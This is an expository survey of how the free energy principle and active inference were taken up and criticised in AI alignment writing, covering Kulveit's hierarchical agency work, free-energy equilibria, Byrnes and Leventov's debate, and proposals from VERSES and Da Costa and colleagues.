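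A commenter agreed that inferring values is hard but didn't see why predictive processing made it harder. Standard decision theory already has trouble separating beliefs from desires. In a version worked out by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. Suppose an agent thinks A and B are equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. Multiplying each probability by 1 + U/2, where U is the utility, and dividing each utility by the same factor gives a new agent that thinks A is 75% likely and values it at 0.67, and thinks B is 25% likely and values it at −2. Both agents rank every proposition in the same order, so even complete knowledge of someone's preferences doesn't reveal what they believe. The same method works for any number of possibilities, as long as the average utility is zero and no utility is as low as −2.

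Kulveit replied that this "rotation" is a more limited problem because it leaves the agent's decisions unchanged. The distinction is fair, since the two agents in the example would always choose alike, whereas in Kulveit's model a pessimist and an optimist with the same desires would behave differently. But the commenter also said that one can argue for a mind made of many agents without predictive processing. This seems right, because the example of the three parts uses only voting theory.

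Kulveit's boldest prediction was that people will sometimes act to prove their own models right, even when it harms them. A commenter suspected a social cause, since looking right in front of others has benefits, and suggested testing animals that don't live in groups. An experimenter would make an animal believe it was doing worse at a task than it was, and then correct the feedback. If the animal mainly wanted to reduce prediction error, its performance should first fall to the level it had expected, and only then should it try to improve. The commenter admitted that other explanations would be hard to rule out.

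Kulveit said in the post that he trusted its research questions more than its model of the mind. One of those questions, which he returned to in his later work, was what happens to a system of competing parts when it gets more computing power.

### The Prague group

Kulveit left the Future of Humanity Institute and founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University, which he announced in June 2022. He and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed its core, with Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as early collaborators. By 2024 his collaborators in the group were Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Nora Ammann.

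The group expects a world with many AIs, people, companies and states, none of them strong enough to control the rest, whereas the scenario in much alignment research is one person giving instructions to one AI. The group planned to study "ecosystems" of AI services, and what alignment means when the person giving instructions is divided in the way Kulveit's model describes. An AI that tries to satisfy a divided person has a reason to make that person less divided, which could be dangerous for them.

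The group's most ambitious project is a theory of hierarchical agency, in which an agent, such as a company or a mind, is made of parts that are themselves agents. Kulveit calls something an agent if a description of it in terms of goals is short and accurate. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical account of the cat. By this test, a company, its departments and its employees are all agents. Game theory describes how agents on the same level, such as two companies or two people, deal with each other. Kulveit wants a "vertical" game theory for the relation between a whole and its parts.

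His main example is a cult. The members approve of what they are doing and share the cult's preferences, so comparing utility functions would show complete agreement. Yet the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group. Existing theories can't easily express this. Social choice theory describes how people's votes combine into a decision, but not how an organisation changes the people in it. In a model of a market, influence runs both ways, but only through prices and bids. Cartesian frames, a formalism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for dividing an agent from its environment, leave out goals, so they can't express a company's wish for more loyal employees.

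Kulveit thinks mathematics close to active inference is a better starting point because active inference already has a hierarchy in which several models compete to explain the same input. He told Filan in 2024 that he wouldn't claim the group had succeeded yet, and called the project a moonshot.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded harshly to the group's announcement. He thought that getting one powerful AI to do what its developers intend was far harder and more lethal than any problem between people, companies and governments, that it required different skills, and that nobody had a workable plan for it. In his view, the group had turned to a problem that looked easier and drawn a diagram to suggest that the two were related.

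Kulveit answered that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would develop. He said Yudkowsky expected a sharp break between systems too weak to help and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected gradual progress, in which no single AI could overpower the rest of the world and interactions between systems would matter a great deal. He hoped better mathematics would help keep such a world stable, as the mathematics of deterrence had helped prevent nuclear war. He doubted either of them could change the other's mind.

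Another reader who shared Yudkowsky's reaction said the speed of progress wasn't the reason. Gradual progress would give researchers more chances to notice mistakes, but each powerful system would still have to do what somebody intended. Kulveit's better argument is that even the case of one person and one AI is unclear if the person is divided. But Yudkowsky fears an AI that pursues something no part of the person wants, and Kulveit himself wrote in a 2018 post that the parts of a mind should easily agree that it is better not to die a horrible death. A theory of divided minds would help an AI that already tries to serve people, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build such an AI. Active inference played no part in the exchange.

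### Shards and fixed priors

A researcher working on shard theory, an account of how people and AI systems come to have values, also commented on the announcement. According to the theory, reinforcement learning strengthens whichever computations led to reward, so a network ends up with many partly separate values, or "shards". The commenter imagined a network with three layers, each trained only by reward on its own task. A layer that never learned from rewards for solving mathematics problems would have no values about mathematics. The network's behaviour would be a compromise between layers with different values.

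Kulveit replied that shards were basically the same thing as the agent-like parts in his 2018 post, and as what Friston calls fixed priors. He had read about half of the draft he was commenting on. He also objected to the idea that such parts are a failure of training, and saw them as a practical way for evolution to encode in a predictive brain which states are valuable.

The comparison with Kulveit's agent-like parts works well, but the comparison with fixed priors is looser, because shards form and change through learning, while a fixed prior doesn't change with evidence. Shards have more in common with the goals that Kulveit thinks people learn on top of their fixed priors, such as expecting to wear a sweater in cold weather. The resemblance isn't evidence that shard theory borrowed from Friston, since the commenter explained shard theory entirely in terms of reinforcement learning and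 Kulveit made the connection.

### Language models as active inference agents

The group's best-known use of the theory concerns language models. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that a language model is an unusual active inference agent with one important piece missing. Kulveit told Filan that some people had begun to base safety ideas on the assumption that these models only predict or simulate text. He thought a pure predictor was unstable and would become an agent once it could learn from the effects of its own output.

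The table sets out the comparison. The last row comes from Kulveit's conversation with Filan.

| Active inference | Language models in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Generative model | The trained network |
| Sensory input | Text |
| Perception | Training the network to predict text better |
| Action | The text the model writes, which affects its readers and other software |
| Perceiving the results of action | Mostly missing |
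| Fixed priors | None after pretraining, shallow ones after fine-tuning |

Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison to explain why models state falsehoods as fact. They ask the reader to imagine hearing only scraps of conversation that switch speaker, place and year every few minutes. Someone shouts that heretics must die, and the listener has to guess whether this is history, a fantasy novel or a video game. To a mind with only this input, invented worlds would seem as real as current events. A model also can't easily tell its own earlier words from outside input, so once it has made something up, it treats the invention as evidence. The researchers suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way and marking which words the model wrote itself.

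In 2023 the loop from action back to perception was slow. A model's output might change what people wrote on the internet, and developers might train a new model on that text a year or so later. Filan objected that the loop already closes whenever a model writes a word and then reads it as part of its input. Kulveit agreed in part, but compared this to short-term memory, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

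The paper lists three ways developers might close the loop, from loosest to tightest. New models could learn from older models' output on the internet, developers could fine-tune models on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while in use. The authors expected companies to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, and predicted that models would become more agent-like and more self-aware, and would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions. They illustrated the point about self-awareness with a person who sees a building only through dozens of security cameras, and who can find themselves on the screens most quickly by waving a hand.

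### How the predictions fared

Much of the loop has since closed. The agents of 2025 and 2026 see the results of their actions, and developers update the models' weights through reinforcement learning on the agents' attempts at tasks. In 2023 Kulveit and colleagues considered such training environments only a minimal version of the loop, because a model's actions after release still didn't affect its training. The environments turned out to matter more than they had suggested, but they were right that companies would close the loop and that the resulting systems would be more agent-like.

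These agents don't confirm the paper's explanation, though. The paper predicted that a drive to change the world would arise purely from "the prediction error minimization objective", without any deliberate effort to produce agents. But developers worked hard to produce these agents, and they rewarded models for completing tasks, not for predicting well. Active inference can treat a reward as a fixed prior, but then any successful reinforcement learning would count as support for the theory.

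Ordinary training on text also gives reason to doubt the mechanism, because it adjusts a model to fit the text it receives but doesn't reward the model for making that text easier to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses a certain phrase in 60% of its answers, people use it in 50% of theirs, and the model writes a tenth of all new text. The phrase then appears in 51% of new text. If people copy what they read and developers train the next model on the same text, both will settle at 51%, a rise of one point for people and a fall of nine for the model.

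Now suppose that developers fine-tune every new model to use the phrase 60% of the time. The share among people rises to 51%, then 51.9%, and keeps climbing towards 60%. The model pulls people's usage towards 60% only because developers have fixed its prediction. This fits the worry about political bias that Kulveit described to Filan, that fine-tuned models could pull the rest of the world's text towards the beliefs their developers had fixed. It fits less well with the paper's claim that closing the loop is enough.

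Filan doubted that fine-tuning creates anything as deep as a fixed prior, since people can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit accepted that a person's fixed priors shape everything they learn from birth, whereas developers first train a model to predict and then fine-tune it.

The prediction about self-awareness is hard to test because a model can also learn about itself by reading. Kulveit himself gave the example of models from companies other than OpenAI, which often called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because so much of the text about language models was about ChatGPT. If newer models understand their situation better, they may have learned about it by acting, by reading about models like themselves, or from what their developers told them.

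### Free-energy equilibria

The group's most technical work with active inference researchers is *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak et al., 2024), a theory of how imperfectly rational agents interact, presented at a workshop on human feedback for AI alignment. Kulveit and Gavenčiak came from the Prague group. Lancelot Da Costa had written with Friston on the free energy principle. Conor Heins had co-written a paper about active inference agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023), on which he listed VERSES as an affiliation. David Hyland and Michael Wooldridge were computer scientists at Oxford, and Wooldridge supervised Hyland's doctorate with Julian Gutierrez, another co-author. The remaining co-author was Vojtech Kovarik.

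Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis, gives a later version of the theory with proofs. In a game where each player acts once, player i chooses a policy πᵢ, which gives a probability to each action, and minimises

Gᵢ = KL[πᵢ ‖ πᵢ⁰] − βᵢ E[uᵢ]

Here πᵢ⁰ is the player's habit, meaning what they would do without thinking, and uᵢ is their payoff. The first term is the cost of departing from habit. The number βᵢ measures how rational the player is, in the sense of how much they will depart from habit for a better payoff. The best policy is

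πᵢ(a) ∝ πᵢ⁰(a) exp(βᵢ E[uᵢ | a])

A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can lower their own G while the others keep their policies. Hyland proves that these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, the standard solution in game theory for fully rational players, as every β grows without limit.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what β does. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players have a habit of cooperating 90% of the time. Solving the formula gives:

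| β for both players | Chance that each cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 64% | 2.50 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1.00 |

Making both players more rational leaves both worse off in this game, because their reasoning leads them to abandon a good habit. If one player has a β of 10 and the other a β of 1, the more rational player averages 4.07 and the other 0.23. This example is a small version of the 2018 question about giving competing parts more computing power. It also shows why alignment researchers might want such a theory, since people will increasingly deal with AI systems that calculate better than they do.

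The thesis also covers longer games in which players see only part of what is happening and may coordinate through a shared random signal that assigns each of them a plan. Hyland proves that as every β grows, the corresponding free-energy equilibria can only approach coarse correlated equilibria, which are outcomes in which no player would gain by opting out before hearing their plan. Games with a single move always have at least one free-energy equilibrium, but whether the longer games always have one is an open question.

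The equilibrium proofs assume that players know the rules and one another's payoffs and policies, and that their beliefs about the world stay fixed. The 2024 abstract presents a framework for agents with "biased or incorrect world models". The framework can describe such agents, but the theorems don't cover them.

Active inference contributed less to these results than the name suggests. Hyland points out that the one-move version is equivalent to a form of quantal response equilibrium, which economists already used to model imperfect players. And when preferences come from a fixed utility function, as they do in the theorems, the objective is just expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from habit. An agent with this objective looks for information when it is useful, but has no separate drive to explore. Faced with the hidden coin central to Millidge's argument about expected free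 energy, it would follow its habit. Hyland does derive a term for information gain, but only by also assuming that the agent's model of what it prefers agrees with its ordinary beliefs about what each observation reveals. So the paper is real joint work between the fields, but most of its mathematics does not depend on Friston's theory.

Active inference researchers have taken up the idea. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) cite it in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, a study of groups of active inference agents playing games. They found that expected free energy isn't necessarily minimized for the group as a whole. One therefore can't assume that a group of such agents will behave like one larger agent of the same kind, which matters for hierarchical agency. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which Hyland wrote with two others, uses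 free-energy equilibria to discuss how a society can settle into a state where a few agents control the rest.

### The group's work since 2024

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists five by Kulveit from 2020 to 2025. Three, all workshop papers, draw on active inference: *Predictive Minds*, *Free-Energy Equilibria* and a companion paper from 2024 about a single agent's decisions. The other two appeared at main conferences. One is a 2020 paper from his work on the pandemic, and the other is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 position paper with Ammann, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and two others.

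*Gradual Disempowerment* is about how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. Kulveit had outlined the reasoning to Filan in 2024 as an example of hierarchical agency. Companies and states treat people fairly well partly because they need people's work and thinking. If these institutions move more of their thinking to AI, they can keep pursuing their goals while people lose bargaining power. He compared this to countries that live off oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because their governments depend less on their citizens. Filan pointed to Norway and Australia as exceptions, and Kulveit replied that countries that had good institutions before they became rich in resources may turn out differently.

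That reasoning relies on economics and political science and doesn't require the concept of free energy. It does depend on treating institutions as agents made of other agents, which Kulveit had been doing since at least 2022. He had hoped active inference would supply the mathematics for that idea, but the idea has proved useful without it.

The group had also been running experiments that didn't depend on active inference. By 2024 it worked mainly on the mathematics of imperfectly rational agents and on how language models negotiate. In one setup, a model buying a car for a user negotiates with a seller's model that insists the deal is amazing. Developers train models to be helpful, but the buyer's model shouldn't simply do what the seller's model tells it. MATS describes Kulveit's current research, without mentioning active inference, as the study of systems composed of people and AIs,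 and "mathematical theories of cooperation and kindness across scales".

The theoretical work has continued most visibly in Hyland's April 2026 thesis, where Hyland thanks Gavenčiak and Da Costa as mentors. Hyland describes the emergence of a group-level agent from interacting parts as a particularly promising application of free-energy equilibria, and calls the question of how a group comes to have coherent beliefs and desires "largely unsolved".

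## Why did some alignment writers take up the free energy principle and others drop it?

At least one person brought Friston's theory to alignment researchers before Kulveit did. In December 2016, two years before Kulveit's post on multi-agent minds, a user shared two essays on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small technical site that preceded the Alignment Forum. One was an introduction to the "free-energy theory of mind", and the other was about free energy, reinforcement and utility. LessWrong's reference page, *Free Energy Principle*, still lists both, each with no comments and a score of zero. The author is listed only as IAFF-User-177, so we can't tell from the page who they were or what they did next.

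Eli Sennesh discussed the free energy principle in person at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, probably in March 2017. A year later, in a discussion of Scott Alexander's blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), he recalled that everyone at the institute had been "exactly as confused as Scott". There is no sign that Sennesh wrote the 2016 posts.

By then Sennesh was a doctoral student in a lab allied with Friston's branch of neuroscience. He thought of the free energy principle as a language for writing models, and didn't take Friston entirely at his word. He saw a lot of value in the principle's biology but called it "a hot mess" computationally and psychologically.

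Sennesh also argued with a reader about what it means to express a goal as a probability distribution. The reader said that someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not 75% apples and 25% oranges. Sennesh asked why such a person would ever spend money on oranges. That doesn't answer the objection, since someone could value an orange at 1 and still always buy apples. The reader had an evidence objective in mind and Sennesh a divergence objective, a distinction Millidge and colleagues set out in 2021.

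Sennesh stayed in neuroscience. By December 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University and had published a proposal for how the brain might implement predictive coding, according to The Transmitter's *Eli Sennesh talks about bridging predictive coding and NeuroAI*.

### Leventov's proposal

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, was the most persistent advocate of active inference on the alignment forums. He lists it first among his interests in intelligence and agency, and LessWrong's page on the free energy principle lists seven of his posts from July 2022 to February 2023. He was also the last person to edit the page's text, in May 2023, so its favourable account of the theory may reflect his views more than the forum's. He also co-authored *Predictive Minds*.

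Leventov set out his main idea for alignment in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (April 2023). An active inference agent compares plans, which are sequences of predicted states and actions. It takes the first step of the best plan and can then switch to another. An apparent goal is only a predicted state in the current plan, and the agent may drop it at the next step. Leventov concluded that researchers should worry less about goals and more about the generative models that produce the plans.

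He divided a generative model roughly into methodology, science and facts. Methodology covers how to reason, including about ethics. Science covers how the world works, and facts describe its current state. He considered methodology the most important, because people and AI systems that reason in the same way can agree about science and then about the facts. If they agree on all three, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans, and goal alignment "will take care of itself".

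Leventov's example was an AI that people ask to make everyone happy. The AI needs a theory of what happiness is and a way of telling who is happy. It also has to decide whether animals count and whether it would be better to upload people's minds to computers. If it reasons about these questions differently from people, giving it the goal is risky. This is a good argument that shared goals aren't enough, but he also needed to show that shared beliefs are enough.

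A commenter called winstonne, who was in a study group on an active inference textbook, offered a counterexample. Suppose someone copies an agent and puts both copies in a place with enough resources for only one. The copies have to compete even though they have the same beliefs and methods.

For example, suppose each copy is an active inference agent with a fixed prior that gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed. Being fed then carries a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and going hungry a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If only one copy can eat, their surprises always add up to 2.41, so either can lower its own only by raising the other's. The conflict would disappear if both had a fixed prior that one of them would eat, no matter which, but that is a different goal, and their shared knowledge of the world would not lead them to it.

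Leventov accepted the objection as "a valid caveat" and said the post should have taken more account of game theory. But the problem goes beyond scarcity. Two agents could know the same things about tea and kettles while one has a fixed prior for hot tea and the other for cold. Leventov's categories have no obvious place for fixed priors, unless good ethical reasoning would lead every agent to the same ones. Aligning generative models guarantees aligned goals only if fixed priors count as part of the models, in which case aligning the models already includes aligning the goals.

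### What Byrnes unlearned

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a background in physics, studies the brain to learn how to make brain-like AI safe. One of the first things he read on the subject was *Surfing Uncertainty*, the philosopher Andy Clark's book on predictive processing. He later wrote, in the comments on his own post about Friston, that much of his progress since then had involved "un-learning" many of the ideas he got from the book.

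In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes begins with what he likes. He accepts the core of predictive processing as an account of the cortex and thalamus. He also likes the idea that the brain's generative model includes a person's own actions, so that someone about to stand up predicts that their head will move. He doesn't object to describing this with equations that contain a term called variational free energy. But he rejects Friston's attempt to explain the whole brain this way, including the brainstem circuits that regulate the heart.

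The main idea Byrnes gave up was that predicting and wanting are one process. His reason is that when a prediction fails, the senses show what the right prediction would have been, but when an action fails, nothing shows which action would have worked. A darts player who misses the board can see where the dart went, but not which arm movement would have hit the bullseye. Byrnes concludes that the brain must learn to act partly by trial and error, with a different algorithm from the one it uses to learn to predict.

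Byrnes's argument is convincing for darts but less so for simple movements, because in the reflex circuit that Adams and colleagues describe, the error does show which way to correct the limb. Byrnes would probably call that ordinary feedback control. His argument works best for actions whose results are delayed or hard to foresee.

Keeping desires and beliefs apart also helps explain why people aren't more prone to wishful thinking. In the same discussion, Byrnes noted that he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a large wad of cash. In his account of the brain, sensory errors train the model of the world, while a separate system learns to estimate reward, so wanting the cash does little to make a person expect it. He thought Friston's followers made the problem worse by mixing desires and beliefs in a single framework. Kulveit also thinks that people confuse what they wish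 for with what they expect, but he focuses on how often this happens and takes it as evidence for active inference.

In December 2024 Byrnes restated this complaint more briefly, saying that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. He said he had never seen an active inference researcher deal with this in a way that made sense to him. The equations do allow for it, because an agent that plans by expected free energy has one distribution for what it prefers and another for what it predicts. It can prefer hot tea while predicting that the tea will be cold. But this means the theory still separates beliefs from desires, even though both are called beliefs.

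Byrnes also thinks that stretching the word "prediction" makes it easy to overlook what is special about the cortex, which is its ability to build a detailed model of the world and use it for planning. A weather computer produces a signal designed to match tomorrow's weather, but a thermostat "predicts" a constant room temperature only in the sense that it switches on the heater when the room gets cold.

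Byrnes suggests a quiz to show whether it is more useful to think in terms of feedback control or active inference. One question asks what happens if two thermostats, one set to 18 degrees and the other to 21, control a heater that runs only when both call for heat. Anyone who thinks in terms of feedback can see that the heater will keep the room at about 18. In the active inference description, the thermostat set to 21 keeps "predicting" 21 degrees indefinitely and never gets it. Byrnes once designed an unusually complicated control system before he had heard of active inference, and he says that knowing about it wouldn't have helped.

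### How Millidge's concession became an argument

Byrnes's first criticism, in a March 2023 post, is that the free energy principle is "an unfalsifiable tautology". He says its own proponents accept this, and names Millidge and Friston. Millidge was an odd choice of proponent, since he had already left academia for Conjecture by then. Millidge and Sennesh had both tried to explain the principle to Byrnes, who thanks them for their patience.

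In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Millidge agreed that no experiment could strictly refute the principle, but he thought the same was true of the principle of least action in physics, which is extremely useful. To show that unfalsifiable principles can still be better or worse, he invented a "Principle of Prime Action", under which particles move so that a certain quantity is always a prime number. Someone ingenious enough could describe any motion this way, but the resulting laws would probably be very complicated. He proposed judging a principle by its simplicity, the discoveries it leads to, and the range of things it applies to.

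On the second test, he thought it was too early to say. On the third, he saw a serious risk that the principle was true of almost nothing. Its mathematics assumed that a system's random fluctuations have a particular simple form, that the system has settled into a steady state, and that it has a Markov blanket. No living thing is strictly in a steady state, because organisms age and die. Nobody knew whether the results would still hold if the assumptions were slightly wrong, as results in physics do when a planet is treated as a single point.

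Byrnes also ends up asking whether the principle is useful. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, is a tautology too, but physicists keep running into it even when they try to avoid it. Byrnes had never met a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it, so he felt entitled to ignore the principle. Insiders had admitted that it is a tautology in order to ask a more precise question, but Byrnes took the same point as a reason to drop the principle. Unlike Millidge, who thought the principle might not apply even to the brain, Byrnes treats it as true of anything that keeps itself alive and intact.

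### Leventov's reply

Leventov responded the next day with *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He accepted the comparison with Noether's theorem but said the theory had changed a lot since 2022, partly because Friston and colleagues had reformulated it for systems without a steady state. The reformulation removes one of the conditions Millidge had worried about, but it doesn't provide the example Byrnes wanted of the principle being useful.

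Leventov's example was DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simulation of the video game *Pong*. The neurons received a regular electrical signal when they hit the ball and a random one when they missed. Their play improved within five minutes, as one would expect if neurons act to make their input more predictable. Leventov thought this would be hard to explain without active inference. A commenter on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* thought the neurons had improved only very slightly, and didn't see how to rule out some form of reinforcement learning, with the random signal acting as a punishment. The experiment is interesting, but it doesn't show that active inference is needed to explain the results.

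Leventov agreed that brains almost always implement predicting and acting separately, but said researchers should also study the system they form together. He compared this to a pair of neural networks that train against each other, where studying each network alone would miss most of what happens. This is reasonable, though he concedes Byrnes's point about algorithms.

Leventov made a larger concession about the theory's foundations. He was unconvinced by the step in Friston's papers from a principle about what a system's internal states imply about the present to a theory of agents that plan for the future. He preferred to treat active inference as inspired by the free energy principle, not derived from it. The charge of tautology then no longer applies to active inference, because it makes claims that could be wrong. But the principle no longer supports it either, so it has to be judged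 against reinforcement learning on its merits. Leventov argued that active inference is more general, because it becomes a common form of reinforcement learning under certain conditions. Millidge had found the two so close that this generality made little practical difference.

Leventov's "biggest problem" with active inference, which Byrnes hadn't raised, was that it assumes an agent can combine all its beliefs into a single consistent model. Leventov thought most minds can't. Suppose someone can consider only two of three yes-or-no questions at a time, and always gives opposite answers to the two. Each pair of answers makes sense, but no single set of beliefs can produce all of them, because at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must be the same. Researchers call this contextuality, and some model it with the mathematics of quantum theory. Leventov therefore called active inference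 "doomed" as a general theory of agency, but in the way Newton's mechanics was doomed, so it could still be useful. He may have been too pessimistic, because a modeller can often repair such a case by adding a variable for the pair of questions the person is considering, though this makes the model more complicated.

Readers on LessWrong gave Byrnes's post 155 points and Leventov's reply 27. Votes partly reflect how well known a writer is, but these scores aren't evidence that Leventov persuaded many readers.

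### Leventov's work since 2023

Leventov's last post with active inference in its title dates from December 2023. Five days later, he and his collaborators published a plan for the *Gaia Network*, which they had developed with experts in collective intelligence and active inference. Through the network, people, companies and AI systems would connect their models of different parts of the world, much as the web connects pages, and use them to make decisions together. Free energy would serve as a common unit of account. The plan is a practical version of his proposal to align beliefs first. He still describes himself as a founding member of the consortium behind the network.

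Leventov's other writing has moved further from the theory. In the summer of 2024 he wrote mainly about database storage, and in June 2025 about AI agents that people could run themselves without depending on large companies. In a more recent note about coding agents, he complains that they are capable enough but "will go not in the direction I want", because he finds it hard to put his taste in software into words. He predicts that AI engineers will take over the problem of aligning agents from safety researchers. The note is in tension with his earlier proposal, since a coding agent can share most of a programmer's knowledge of software and still build something the programmer doesn't want.

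### Definitions and algorithms

Another commenter under Byrnes's post defended the free energy principle as an attempt to define what an agent is in terms consistent with physics. Reinforcement learning assumes a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and the commenter thought a theory of the mind shouldn't. Byrnes answered that definitions and algorithms are different subjects. He said that if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could work out everything it would do and wouldn't miss a rigorous definition of its beliefs.

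Leventov couldn't make that assumption, because he wanted to discuss AI systems that nobody had built yet. In 2023 he didn't know whether the first human-level AI would be a reinforcement learning agent, some kind of language model or a swarm of simpler systems. This uncertainty made a theory that applies to both bacteria and people attractive to him. Byrnes thought the same breadth made it a poor place to start learning about the human brain.

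Kulveit and Millidge fit this pattern too. Kulveit wanted a physics of intelligent systems that would cover companies as well as minds, and he kept active inference despite doubting parts of it. Millidge wanted better algorithms, and he lost interest when active inference turned out to offer few that reinforcement learning lacked. Sennesh is a partial exception, because he wanted to know how the brain computes and still stayed. But he settled on predictive coding, which is close to the part Byrnes kept.

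Because nobody knows what future AI will look like, it is reasonable to want a general language for describing agents. Alignment researchers need such a language above all to describe how an agent that understands people perfectly well could still want something else. Leventov's proposal failed to do this, and Byrnes had identified the weakness a month before Leventov published the proposal.

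## What happened when active inference researchers wrote about alignment?

Leventov hoped that people and AI systems with a common model of the world would come to share goals. VERSES had already published a plan for AI based on the same hope in December 2022. In that plan, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) argued that shared goals come from shared narratives, which shared generative models provide. Millidge was one of the 20 authors, though he had left VERSES by then. Other active inference researchers have since written about alignment at greater length. The most detailed proposal, from 2024, is for an AI that learns a person's generative model and acts on the preferences in that model.

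### The VERSES white paper

The white paper describes a network in which people and machines pass beliefs to one another. Someone in a dark room might feel a tail, then several legs, then a trunk, and work out that they are with an elephant. Six people spread around the room would work this out faster by calling out what they feel, as long as they all know what a trunk is. Friston and colleagues want AI systems to exchange beliefs this way, along with a measure of confidence in each one.

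The paper discusses alignment in a single paragraph. It presents the problem as matching people's values with those of "hypothetical conscious AI agents", although most alignment researchers would worry about a powerful AI whether or not it was conscious. Its proposed answer is "sympathetic" intelligence, the ability to share parts of one's generative model and to see things as another agent does. The paper notes that this could still end badly, for example if everyone came to think alike or if agents treated each other as predators treat prey, but it doesn't explain how to prevent either outcome. Understanding others isn't enough for alignment, because a predator hunts better if it can predict its prey. Having the same model isn't enough either, as the earlier example of two copied agents competing for food shows.

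Their more practical suggestion is to build AI from explicit models, so that an auditor could trace how a system reached a conclusion. Wen (2025), at IBM, proposes a related design in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, in which an AI holds its beliefs in ordinary language for people to read. Either design would help only if the system's behaviour depended on the beliefs people could inspect.

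The 2024 revision of the white paper gave a timeframe of two years for sympathetic AI and eight for a worldwide network of it. In 2025, Da Costa and colleagues wrote that agents able to represent others with different generative models had yet to be developed. The two-year deadline had passed when VERSES gave up AI research in June 2026.

### Learning another agent's model

Da Costa and colleagues set out what such an agent would have to learn. Their paper is a research roadmap and contains no new experiments. Friston is a co-author, as are Gavenčiak and Hyland, who also worked on free-energy equilibria.

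They start with how an agent learns about the world in general. In a model of making tea, the states include whether the water is hot now, and the parameters include how fast it cools. The structure specifies which things affect which, for example that the kettle heats the water and the kitchen clock doesn't. Learning all of this from data is called structure learning. If d is the data, m the structure, θ the parameters and s the states, variational free energy splits into

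F = KL[Q(m) ‖ P(m | d)] + E[KL[Q(θ | m) ‖ P(θ | m, d)]] + E[KL[Q(s | m, θ) ‖ P(s | m, θ, d)]] − ln P(d)

The three divergences measure the errors in the agent's beliefs about structure, parameters and states. The agent can reduce them at different speeds, for example by revising its beliefs about states after every observation, about parameters after a small batch of observations, and about structure after a larger batch.

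The hard part is finding the structure, because four variables allow 543 different causal networks without loops, and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸. To narrow the search, the authors would give the agent some of the knowledge that human infants seem to start with. For example, agents, unlike inanimate objects, can affect things at a distance, so if two things interact across a gap, at least one of them must be an agent.

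The AI would then apply the same method to people. It would watch what someone does, estimate what they can see, and look for the generative model that makes their actions most likely. This is much easier if the AI can assume the other agent's model is like its own, but a person's might be very different. The authors point out that researchers in psychiatry already fit models to patients' choices and keep the one that explains them best. But those researchers supply the candidate models, while the AI would have to come up with its own.

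### Well-being as a lack of surprise

Learning someone's model should reveal their preferences, because active inference treats preferences as a kind of prediction. Da Costa and colleagues go further and define a person's well-being at a given moment as

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

Here P(d) is the probability that the person's model assigns to their current data, so harm is the same as surprise. An AI is aligned with someone if it behaves as their model predicts, as an assistant does when it carries out a task the way they intended. The authors admit that a rock lying still can also meet this standard without helping.

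The definition works for a healthy person who expects to stay warm and fed. But someone with chronic pain may have learned to expect pain on 95% of days. For that person, a day in pain has a surprise of 0.05 nats and a pain-free day has a surprise of 3.00, so the definition counts the pain-free day as more harmful. This is a practical example of Byrnes's complaint that people can expect something without wanting it. A defender could answer that the person has a deeper, fixed prior for being free of pain. That may be true, but P(d) combines all the person's predictions into one number, so someone still has to decide which predictions count as preferences.

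### Risk, ambiguity and caution

The AI chooses its own actions by expected free energy, which does keep predictions and preferences apart. Without the terms for the agent's internal states, the paper's version is

G = KL[P(η | a, d) ‖ P(η | d)] + E[−ln P(o | η, d)]

Here η is the state of the outside world, a is an action and o is an observation. P(η | a, d) is what the agent predicts will happen if it takes the action, and P(η | d) is what it prefers. The first term, risk, measures how far the prediction is from the preference. The second, ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state of the world.

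Da Costa and colleagues expect this formula to make an agent cautious. Risk grows if an action could lead to an outcome that has very low probability under the agent's preferences, and ambiguity gives an assistant a reason to ask what a user means before starting work.

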